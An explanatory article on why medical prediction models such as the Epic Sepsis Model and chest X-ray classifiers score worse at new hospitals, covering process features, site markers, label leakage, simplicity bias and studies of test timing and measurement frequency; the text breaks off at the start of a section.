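# Shortcut and Process Features in Medical Prediction Models That Failed Across Hospitals

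## How hospital prediction models are built and scored

A medical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's records or images to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or to develop one soon. Developers build these models from the data of past patients. A model can do well on data from the hospitals that treated those patients but much worse at other hospitals.

The much-studied Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose health record software is used by more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Hundreds of hospitals have switched the model on. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on close to 40,000 stays in their own hospital and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate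 than claimed*.

Both figures may have been calculated correctly. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two groups had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so a model could score well by identifying patients whom doctors were already treating. Other medical models, including some that read X-rays, may have earned their good scores only partly by detecting disease, and partly by picking up what clinicians were doing or which hospital the data came from. A hospital could try to catch this before deployment with a feature audit, which examines what information a model uses and whether that information will mean the same thing where the model will be used.

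The World Health Organization (WHO) describes sepsis as a life-threatening condition in which the immune system's extreme reaction to an infection damages the body's own organs. Early warning matters because treatment is urgent. For patients in septic shock, guidelines summarised by the medical reference service epocrates call for antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour.

### From old records to an alert

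To train a model, developers collect past cases and attach a label to each. The label is the outcome the model should predict, as recorded in the data, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The model predicts the label from features, which are individual pieces of information such as age, heart rate, a laboratory result, or whether someone ordered a drug.

The first version of Epic's model (ESM v1, released in 2018) is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a risk. Training adjusts the weights to fit the predicted risks to the labels, with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic used pooled records from three health care organisations, and that Michigan was not among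 them. The redesigned version (ESM v2, released in 2022) uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic derived this version's 66 features from 900 candidate variables.

Image models differ in that nobody chooses their features or has a list of them to audit. Each training image is a grid of pixels with a label such as "pneumonia", and the features are patterns the neural network learns from these images.

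The training algorithm has no access to the disease itself. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that it cannot distinguish patterns that come from illness from those that come from hospital routine, and uses whatever helps it match the labels. The labels also depend on what clinicians did. In their test of ESM v2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as septic if organ function had worsened around the time of a suspected infection, and they inferred the suspicion from a body fluid culture together with antibiotics. Under this standard definition, a septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated enters the data as "no sepsis".

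Once switched on, the model recalculates a patient's score throughout the stay. ESM v2 produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes; higher scores mean higher risk, but the score is not a probability. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert prompting the clinician to consider treatment. Michigan's operations committee chose a threshold of 6 for ESM v1, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. For ESM v2, which each hospital can tune to its own patients, Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

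### What the accuracy figures measure

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model with an AUROC of 0.63 ranks about 63 of every 100 such pairs of patients correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing.

The AUROC does not reflect how rare the outcome is, because every pair it compares contains one patient with the outcome and one without. Other measures depend on the chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it does reflect the rarity that clinicians experience at the bedside.

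Tuttle and colleagues tested ESM v2 at three hospitals around Boston, where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25 the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded to whole people, that gives:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| No sepsis | 120 | 847 | 967 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The model flags 20 of the 33 septic patients and only about one in eight of the 967 others. Because the patients without sepsis are so much more numerous, there are still six false alerts for each true one. Of the 140 alerts, 20 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 14% (14.5% before rounding the counts). The AUROC in the same analysis was 0.86.

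In general, with a base rate *p*:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If the same model ran with the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where 30% of patients developed sepsis, it would raise 186 true alerts and 87 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 68% of its alerts would be correct. A low positive predictive value therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned the wrong thing, because any model short of near-perfect specificity will produce mostly false alerts when the condition is rare enough.

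### Whose data, and which scores

Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it, which is called internal validation. This detects overfitting, where a model has memorised chance patterns in its training cases, because those patterns do not recur in the held-out cases. If the model relies on a pattern that holds throughout the development hospitals and nowhere else, internal validation will miss it. Detecting that requires external validation, which tests the model on data from other hospitals.

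Lasko and colleagues trace these failures back to the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner put into use in 1961 and which then failed on outside data. They also count a later period at the same hospital as a new site, because practice changes over time. They warn that a model's score can drop because the second hospital defines the label differently, which changes the task, rather than because of anything the model learned. They attribute the Epic sepsis model's lower score at Michigan at least partly to a more careful definition of sepsis.

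Whether a model is evaluated per hospital stay or per prediction can change the result by as much as a change of hospital. A sepsis model scores each patient repeatedly; in the study by Wong and colleagues, the median patient received 11 scores at one health system and 93 at another. Researchers can evaluate the model once per stay, usually by its highest score (encounter-level scoring), or evaluate every score by whether sepsis followed within a set time (prediction-level scoring).

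Tuttle and colleagues evaluated ESM v2 by encounter and by hour on the same patients. At the encounter level, its AUROC was 0.86. For each hour of a stay, they then took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. With this method, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%.

Two asymmetries explain much of the gap. For patients who developed sepsis, the encounter-level analysis covered only the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm on Monday for a patient who became septic on Thursday was not counted. For everyone else it used the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis) and left little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the resulting AUROC does not correspond to any coherent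 clinical question. That seems a little harsh on encounter-level scoring in general. A hospital that wants to put patients on a watchlist does care whether the model flags a stay at all, and prediction-level results also have a weakness, because they change with the time windows the analyst picks. Still, two published AUROCs for a sepsis model are comparable only if both teams scored it the same way.

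### Features that record something other than the disease

A process feature records what the health system did rather than the patient's physical state. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who arrives with chest pain. An order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, indicates that a clinician suspects a heart attack, so a model can learn from the order without the result. If the result is normal, the clinician may drop the suspicion while the model still rates the patient as high-risk. The hour of an order can also be informative, because a test ordered in the middle of the night is less likely to be routine.

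Process features can predict outcomes well. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a model on demographics, admission details and the first day's hospital charges, which list what staff did but contain no test results or vital signs. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that had the full record. The comparison is rough because the two models used different hospitals and different amounts of data.

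A site marker is anything in the data that reveals the hospital, department or machine it came from. For example, two hospitals may file the same laboratory test under different codes, so the code identifies the hospital. The pixels of an X-ray alone can also reveal where it was taken. Site markers help prediction when hospitals differ in how sick their patients are. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of stays with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. A model trained on all four could therefore use site markers alone to give patients in the highest-rate system more than three times the estimated risk of patients in the lowest-rate system.

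A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the development data but stops doing so when care practices, equipment or patient mix change. For example, in the data behind a 1997 model of death from pneumonia, patients who also had asthma survived more often than others because hospitals were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. But the model's users wanted to know whom they could safely send home, and asthma makes survival less likely without that care. Lasko and colleagues object to blaming the model, because it correctly predicted what its developers trained it to predict, which was survival with usual hospital care. The objection is fair and fits the definition, since whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where and for what purpose somebody uses the model.

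Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information that reveals the label but would be missing or useless when the prediction is needed. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this problem in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*. They trained models to predict death in hospital using only the billing codes from the same stay, which staff finalise after discharge, and reached AUROCs of about 0.97. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. This mistake is common in published models. Of 92 that predicted an outcome within the same stay, all using one public family of intensive-care and emergency data, 37 took such codes as inputs.

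These categories overlap, and an antibiotic order in a sepsis model can belong to several. It is a process feature because it records a clinician's decision. It leaks the label if the prediction comes after that decision, because the clinician then gets an alert about sepsis they already suspect. Kamran and colleagues warn that models with treatments among their inputs are especially prone to this. The order becomes a shortcut if the model moves to a hospital whose doctors prescribe antibiotics more freely. The pneumonia model's shortcut, asthma, was not a process feature, because asthma is a fact about the patient's body.

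Not every process feature is a shortcut. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses signs of worry in how nurses document their patients, including how often and when they assess them (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues trained the model at one US health system, validated it at another, and then ran a year-long trial at both (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). They randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to display the risk score or to continue usual care. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose care teams saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

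CONCERN depends on staff behaviour as heavily as any model that uses antibiotic orders, but its score can give doctors new information. A nurse's unease may be in the chart for hours without reaching the doctor who could act on it, and the score passes it on. This benefit still depends on nurses charting as they did in the training data. If a hospital began to require hourly checks on every patient, the same feature could become a shortcut.

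## Why training rewards clinicians' actions and hospital markers

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average error on past patients. A common measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis and the patient has it, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the patient does not have it, the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22.

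The average loss does not depend on why a feature is predictive, so the algorithm cannot distinguish signs of illness from traces of hospital routine. A new feature can lower the loss by at most the information it carries about the label beyond the other inputs. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this reduction can come entirely from judgments clinicians had already made. A penalty on large weights, like the one in ESM v1, does not help because it depends on the size of a weight, not on where the feature came from.

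### How care and location enter the data

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe hospital care as a loop. Illness changes the patient's body, a clinician examines the patient and forms a belief about what is wrong, and that belief leads to tests and treatments that change the body again. Sepsis can therefore enter the record in two ways. It can raise blood lactate, which appears in a test result. It can also make the patient look ill, so that a doctor suspects sepsis and orders the lactate test, and the order itself appears in the record whatever the result.

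How doctors respond to a patient's illness depends on their training, staffing and local rules about whom to test. All of these can differ between hospitals while the disease stays the same, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest this is one reason hospitals find they have to retrain models on their own patients. Treatment can also prevent the outcome the model is meant to predict, as it did for the asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

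Site markers don't depend on a clinician's suspicion to get into a model. A hospital's scanners, software and habits of positioning patients determine how its X-rays look, while its location and specialties determine which patients it sees, and so how many of them have pneumonia. Because the hospital influences both, the look of an image is correlated with the disease in data pooled across hospitals, and a model can use that correlation to make better predictions. Within one hospital this shared cause no longer varies, so the correlation disappears unless departments differ in the same way, for instance because the sickest patients get their X-rays from a portable machine.

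### An X-ray model that uses only the hospital

Suppose developers pool 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, 300 of which show pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, 10 of which do. A model that detects only the hospital minimizes its log loss by assigning a 30% risk to every image from A and a 1% risk to every image from B.

The AUROC compares each of the 310 images with pneumonia to each of the 1,690 without, which makes 523,900 pairs. In 297,000 of them the pneumonia image comes from A and the other from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 7,000 it is the other way round and the model is wrong. The remaining 219,900 pairs come from the same hospital, so the scores tie and each pair counts as half:

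AUROC = (297,000 + 219,900 / 2) / 523,900 ≈ 0.78

At either hospital alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Real data show the same effect as these invented numbers. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) sorted X-rays by hospital system and got an AUROC of 0.861.

Nobody would knowingly deploy a model that only recognized the hospital. Training is more likely to produce a model that also reads the lungs, which makes the problem harder to spot. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 within each hospital but also ranks every image from A above every image from B. It correctly ranks 80% of the 219,900 same-hospital pairs and all 297,000 pairs that match a positive image from A with a negative image from B, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. A third hospital that bought the model because of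 that figure should expect 0.80 at best.

### A sepsis model that uses only the lactate order

Hospital C has 1,000 patients, 40 of them with sepsis, and its doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect something serious.

| | Lactate ordered | Not ordered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No sepsis | 144 | 816 | 960 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A model whose only input is whether a lactate test was ordered, with no access to the result, learns a risk of 20% for patients with an order (36 of 180) and about 0.5% for those without one (4 of 820). For a yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here (0.90 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.875. The model's log loss is 0.115, compared with 0.168 for giving everyone the base rate of 4%, so training favors keeping the feature.

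Hospital D has the same number of septic patients but tests everyone on arrival. Because every patient has an order, the model gives them all a score of 20%, and the AUROC is 0.5. The log loss rises to 0.279, which is worse than using no features, because the average predicted risk is five times the actual average.

Even at hospital C, the 0.875 overstates how useful the model is. The model gives the four patients whose sepsis nobody suspected a risk of 0.5%, about an eighth of the average, although they would benefit most from an early warning.

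### Why neural networks favour simple features

Minimizing loss explains why a model uses a shortcut that adds information, but not why it might rely on that shortcut and neglect a better feature in the same data. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple patterns first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data to measure this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. A simple feature needs only one piece, while a complex feature needs several because it arranges the classes in alternating bands.

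Shah and colleagues found that when simple and complex features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Shuffling the simple feature in the test data reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. In a version with images, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and not the vehicle, although one of the networks could identify the vehicle alone with 95.4% accuracy.

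In the experiment most relevant to medicine, the researchers weakened the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and stopped at about 95% accuracy. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple feature. A medical model might therefore rely on a hospital marker even when the signs of disease are better predictors.

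That last step is a conjecture. Shah and colleagues proved their result for one artificial dataset and a network with a single hidden layer, and they only hypothesised that misleading features in real data tend to be simple. The conjecture is plausible for a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, which is a simpler feature than the faint and varied signs of early pneumonia. It applies less to the Epic models, which are a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, because the arithmetic in the lactate example is enough to explain them.

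Later work has made the bias look more conditional. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier studies had relied on partly synthetic images for want of a general definition of a feature, and supplied a rigorous account for small networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one genuine feature and one shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction α of cases. The shortcut dominates when

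shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > genuine feature's strength

Strength here means the size of the signal in the input. If training starts from zero weights, the two sides are proportional to the first updates of the two weights. A shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time needs to be 1.25 times as strong as the genuine feature, and one that agrees 75% of the time needs to be twice as strong. An experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which added a misleading pixel to images of digits, fits this pattern. The simplicity bias of ordinary training helped while the pixel was faint, because it kept the network relying on the digit. Once the pixel was bright, the same bias favoured the pixel, and Muon, a training method that learns features more evenly, did better.

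The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest total description of the data, which consists of a fixed cost for describing the model and a cost for its errors that grows with every case. A complex model becomes worthwhile when

number of cases > extra cost of describing the model / saving per case

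If a rule for reading the lungs took 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for reading a hospital marker, but saved 0.1 bits per image, the theory predicts that a network would switch to the lungs at about 100,000 images. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points.

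Their second scenario suggests that more data from the same hospitals may not fix the problem. The images in each group carried watermarks from that group's own set, so a network that memorised the watermarks could work out which group an image came from. With enough data, the networks did this and stopped using the digit, which was the only feature that would have worked on a new group. A network trained on a large pooled X-ray collection might likewise stop using the crude markers at first and later learn subtle ones. However, the theory assumes that a model either uses a feature or ignores it, which is a simplification for real X-rays.

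A network that relies on a shortcut can still learn the disease signal. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of networks trained on the digit-and-vehicle images and found that they generally did pick up the vehicle, although Shah and colleagues had thought that signal vanished. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found something similar in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on data where three quarters of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and three quarters of the negative images did not.

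The network's AUROC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on images that broke it, where it usually ranked a drained patient without a pneumothorax above an undrained patient who had one. Kina and Petersen attribute this to calibration, because ordinary training fits the scores for each recognisable group to that group's own disease rate, just as the hospital-only model gave 30% to A and 1% to B. When they rescaled the scores as if both groups had the same rate, the AUROC became 0.73 on both sets of images. The network had therefore learned something about collapsed lungs, but the drain's effect on the scores had hidden it. The test used only 100 images, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The correction also works only if somebody knows which patients have drains.

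### Information from the future and information from suspicion

Some inputs help a model only because its developers made a mistake in assembling the data. Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake in which developers cut off the records of septic patients at the onset of sepsis but keep everyone else's up to discharge. Events that usually come shortly before a patient goes home, such as weaning from a ventilator, then appear mostly in records labelled "no sepsis", and even the number of hours since admission helps predict the label.

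Billing codes from the end of a stay are a clearer case. The documentation for MIMIC, the public database in which Ramadan and colleagues studied this problem, warns against using these codes to predict outcomes of the same admission. Developers can catch such errors by reconstructing what the record contained at the time of each prediction and discarding anything added later.

A lactate order passes that check. Suppose a doctor orders the test at 14:00 and the model runs at 14:15. The model can legitimately use the order, which is already in the record, but the order is there only because somebody suspected an illness. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 18:00, an evaluation will count the model's alert as almost four hours of warning, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

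Lasko and colleagues also count traces of treatment as leaks, whereas Yang and colleagues separate them from future information because the timing of those traces is valid. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Future information is always an error and should always be removed, but information that depends on a clinician's suspicion is a problem for some uses and an asset for others, and it is much harder to remove. A worried nurse takes a patient's blood pressure more often, so the number of readings can reflect that worry even when the model's inputs include no orders.

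### The premise behind a validated score

A hospital that expects to match a sepsis model's reported AUROC of 0.875 assumes that the model's scores will have the same distribution among its own septic patients as among those in the test, and the same for patients without sepsis. Those two distributions determine the AUROC. For the positive predictive value to carry over, the base rate has to match as well.

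The premise is more believable for some features than for others. Shared human biology gives some reason to accept it for a measurement of the body. For a lactate order, it holds only if doctors at both hospitals test the same kinds of patients. It cannot hold for a marker that separates hospital A from hospital B, because within any single hospital the scores no longer vary with the marker.

Internal validation cannot test the premise, because the held-out patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. Zech and colleagues point out that a test set indicates performance elsewhere only if it resembles the data there. Suppose the developers at hospital C hold back a random half of their patients. About 18 of the 20 septic patients and 72 of the 480 others should have a lactate order, which again gives an AUROC of 0.875. Testing on ten times as many patients would narrow the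 margin of error around 0.875 but would not move the estimate closer to 0.5.

External validation tests the premise only for the hospitals included. If the outside hospital also orders lactate on suspicion, the model will score well there and still fail at D. Pooling several outside hospitals into one AUROC can also mislead, because many of the pairs then compare patients from different hospitals. Reporting a separate AUROC for each hospital avoids this.

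Real process features sometimes improve predictions at new hospitals and sometimes don't. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) describes the effect of adding observation patterns, meaning traces of how staff monitored the patient, to a model that predicts death in intensive care. In MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single Boston hospital, the patterns lowered the log loss by 0.0056. When the researchers moved that model to eICU, a database of many US hospitals, the patterns raised the average loss by 0.0011, a difference small enough to be chance, and helped in only 48% of the hospitals. When the researchers trained the model on eICU instead, the patterns improved predictions both at eICU hospitals held out of the training and in MIMIC-IV. A likely reason is that a model trained across many hospitals can benefit only from habits that most of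 them share.

### Where process features are legitimate

For many purposes, a model does not need to be ahead of the doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models for hospital logistics, staffing and prognoses for whole groups of patients. A manager who needs to know how many intensive care beds to staff tomorrow has no reason to exclude doctors' orders, which contain expert opinion on that question. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose running a model of clinicians' actions alongside one that reads the scans directly. If the doctors' actions imply low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the model has misread the scan or the doctors have missed something, and both possibilities are worth checking.

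Ranking patients who are already under investigation is another reasonable use. A lactate order can't help rank the 180 patients at hospital C who all have one, but the lactate result and later actions, such as a repeat test or a call to a specialist, may help. A model could combine these to help a stretched team decide whom to see first. If evaluators score the model only on those 180 patients, the score won't include the benefit of knowing whom clinicians first suspected. The same model would be a poor way to screen the other 820.

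CONCERN, the early warning system based on nurses' documentation, is designed to measure clinicians' behaviour. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021), colleagues rarely read the worries that nurses write down, and electronic records have no good equivalent of the coloured note that a nurse could once clip to the front of a paper chart. In the later trial, patients whose teams saw the score were roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. One would expect this increase if the nurses' concern was reaching people who could act on it.

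Even in legitimate use, a model can change the clinicians' habits that its predictions rely on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that a doctor who sees an unexpectedly high score may order unusual tests to find out why. Those orders then become inputs to the next prediction, in a combination that may never have appeared in the training data.

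## Record studies of what test orders and timing predict

The lactate order at hospital C was an invented example. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much real orders predict, using the records of 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the records still listed the patient as alive in July 2009. The paper calls this three-year survival, although the records held no dates of death and the interval was closer to four years for patients last seen at the start of the period.

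The study covered 272 laboratory tests. These were all the tests, except HIV tests, that had a numerical result and that the hospitals had ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year.

### Timing against results in 272 tests

In their first experiment, Agniel and colleagues set aside the test results and estimated whether patients who had each test were more likely to die than other patients, after adjusting for age, sex and race. The order alone was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even after a correction for multiple comparisons. For 211 tests, an order was associated with a higher risk of death, and blood gases had some of the strongest associations. An order was associated with a lower risk for the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups. In a study this large, even a weak association can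 be statistically significant, so the 86% shows how common the associations are but not how strong.

The second experiment compared a test's result with its timing as predictors. For each patient and each kind of test, the researchers picked one observation at random from the year. One model used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. Another used the hour and weekday of the order. A third used both sets of information, and all three included age, sex and race. For patients with an earlier test of the same kind, the researchers also ran versions that added its details and counted the hours between the two tests as timing. The models were a form of logistic regression that can fit curves, because very low and very high results can both be dangerous.

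The researchers could build models from consecutive pairs of results for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of these, neither the timing nor the results of the tests improved predictions based on age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than the result for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), and worse for the other 56. The best model used both for 127 tests, so timing usually added to the result instead of replacing it.

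The 68% figure applies to repeated tests, where much of timing's advantage came from the interval between tests. That interval was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, ahead of the result (56) and the hour (47). With only one observation per patient, there is no interval to use, and results and timing performed about equally well. The result or its flag was then the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday for 118.

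Timing did better still when the outcome was readmission within 30 days. It beat the result for 56 of 70 tests (80%).

### A white cell count at 4 am

The researchers examined one test in detail, the white blood cell count, which can rise with an infection and fall with some cancer treatments. A normal count is roughly 4,000 to 10,000 cells per microlitre. Of the 227,505 patients who had the test, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. Those figures imply that about 96.1% of patients who did not have the test survived. Tested patients were older on average, but their odds of death were still 45% higher after adjustment for age, sex and race.

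Without regard to timing, the results behave as a doctor would expect. Survival was 94.3% after a normal count, 86.7% after a low one and 87.9% after a high one. Timing can cancel or reverse that order:

| When the hospital did the count | Result | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Sunday | Normal | 87.8% |
| Wednesday | Low | 87.4% |
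| Wednesday | High | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last count | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last count | High | 95.3% |

A patient with a normal count at 4 am was more likely to die than one with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered then is a bad sign even if the result is normal.

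Routine scheduling could also explain part of the association between the hour of a test and survival. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), hospitals do routine blood draws early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A 4 am count may therefore show only that the patient was an inpatient, not that anybody was worried that night. Agniel and colleagues checked this by separating inpatients from everyone else, which explained some of the association but not all of it. The hour is a process feature under both explanations, but moving routine draws to 6 am would affect only the part of the association due to scheduling.

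The hour of a test can also partly reflect biology, since certain test values rise and fall naturally over a day. However, researchers first attributed a daily pattern in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling sicker patients more often.

The October 2018 correction to *Biases in electronic health record data* changes only the vertical axis on the graph of survival by hour, which should run from 0.6 to 1.0, so the percentages in the table are still correct.

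A bigger limitation is that the models were deliberately crude, each using only one kind of test. A working hospital model has dozens of results, along with diagnoses and drugs, and these would provide much of the same information as the hour of a test, such as whether the patient is in intensive care. Agniel and colleagues were not trying to build an accurate model, and they warn that one built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

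### Measurement frequency and missing values

A test is often missing from a record because no clinician thought the patient needed it. Its absence therefore helps to predict the outcome, which statisticians call informative missingness. Agniel and colleagues built on earlier work of this kind, including an analysis of 70 laboratory tests in 14,000 patients by Pivovarov and colleagues, who found that the time between measurements adds information to the results. But Agniel and colleagues also cite a study by Dahlem, who found that the timing of diagnosis codes predicted relatively little.

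Sicker patients have much more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and grouped them by the anaesthetist's standard rating of overall health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. Researchers who include only patients with plenty of data will therefore study a sicker group.

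Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, compared how well measurement patterns and a full set of results predicted death within the next 12 hours, a comparison Agniel and colleagues had not made. They used data on 23,426 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database. A model using the patients' vital signs, laboratory results and background reached an AUROC of 0.85. Another, using only how often staff took each measurement and how many hours passed without one, reached 0.76. A model using both sets of data reached 0.86, but the published version, *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (2025), reports that its gain over the first model was not statistically significant.

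Measurement counts did better in a test on sepsis. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, forecast sepsis 12 hours ahead using only the hour of the stay and the number of times staff had taken each measurement in the previous six hours. This model scored 0.761 on patients it had not seen, and adding clinical values raised the score only to 0.779.

The two results differ partly because the researchers added the measured values and the timing and counts in a different order. Shi and colleagues began with the values and gained 0.01 from adding counts, whereas Hendel began with timing and counts and gained 0.018 from adding values. Staff measure deteriorating patients more often, so the two kinds of information overlap, and whichever is added second improves the model little. A small gain from adding counts is therefore poor evidence that a model would make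 little use of them. The outcomes may also matter, because a sepsis label usually depends on clinicians' orders and so is closer to the behaviour recorded in the counts than a label of death, which doesn't depend on orders.

Measurement patterns can also help a model recognise individual patients. Hendel trained a classifier to judge whether two records came from the same patient, and it reached an AUROC of 0.879 from measurement counts alone. This fell to 0.685 when the records from different patients had similar data, so much of the signal reflected the kind of patient rather than the individual. Recognition becomes a problem when developers split the hours of one stay between the training and test data. Hendel found that carrying the last measurement forward, a common way of filling gaps, then appeared to improve the sepsis forecast by 0.163, compared with 0.046 when no test patient appeared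 in the training data.

Some researchers treat missing laboratory values as useful information. The early warning model in *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) replaces a missing value with a normal one, which in effect trusts the clinician's decision not to order the test. The model was less accurate when the researchers filled the gaps with averages or statistical estimates instead. In a separate comparison, adding a yes-or-no input for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests raised the AUROC of a model with five vital signs and age from 0.831 to 0.849. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (2025) similarly recommends respecting the usual patterns of test ordering over collecting exhaustive data.

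That advice is sensible for accuracy at a hospital whose habits stay the same, but it is riskier for a patient whose illness nobody has noticed, because the missing tests count as normal and lower the patient's score.

How often staff take measurements also varies with the patient and the place. After adjusting for severity of illness, Shi and colleagues found that staff recorded an average of 12.2 temperatures in the first day for patients over 65 and 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. They recorded about 5% fewer blood pressures for Hispanic patients than for white patients. These gaps may not reflect how ill the patients were, but a model trained on the counts could rate some groups as sicker because of them.

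*Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (2026) covers residents of 493 long-term care facilities. The share of missing entries ranged from 5.5% to 12.1% by region. Residents with no follow-up assessment of their daily activities had roughly 14 to 17 times the odds of dying within six months as those with one. Some may have died before the assessment was due, in which case the missing assessment would reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

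### Looking over clinicians' shoulders

Staff watch patients unusually closely in intensive care. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues studied ordinary admissions on a much larger scale, covering 42,896,026 stays of more than a day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They asked whether prediction models build on what clinicians know or only put a number on a risk that the clinician already suspects.

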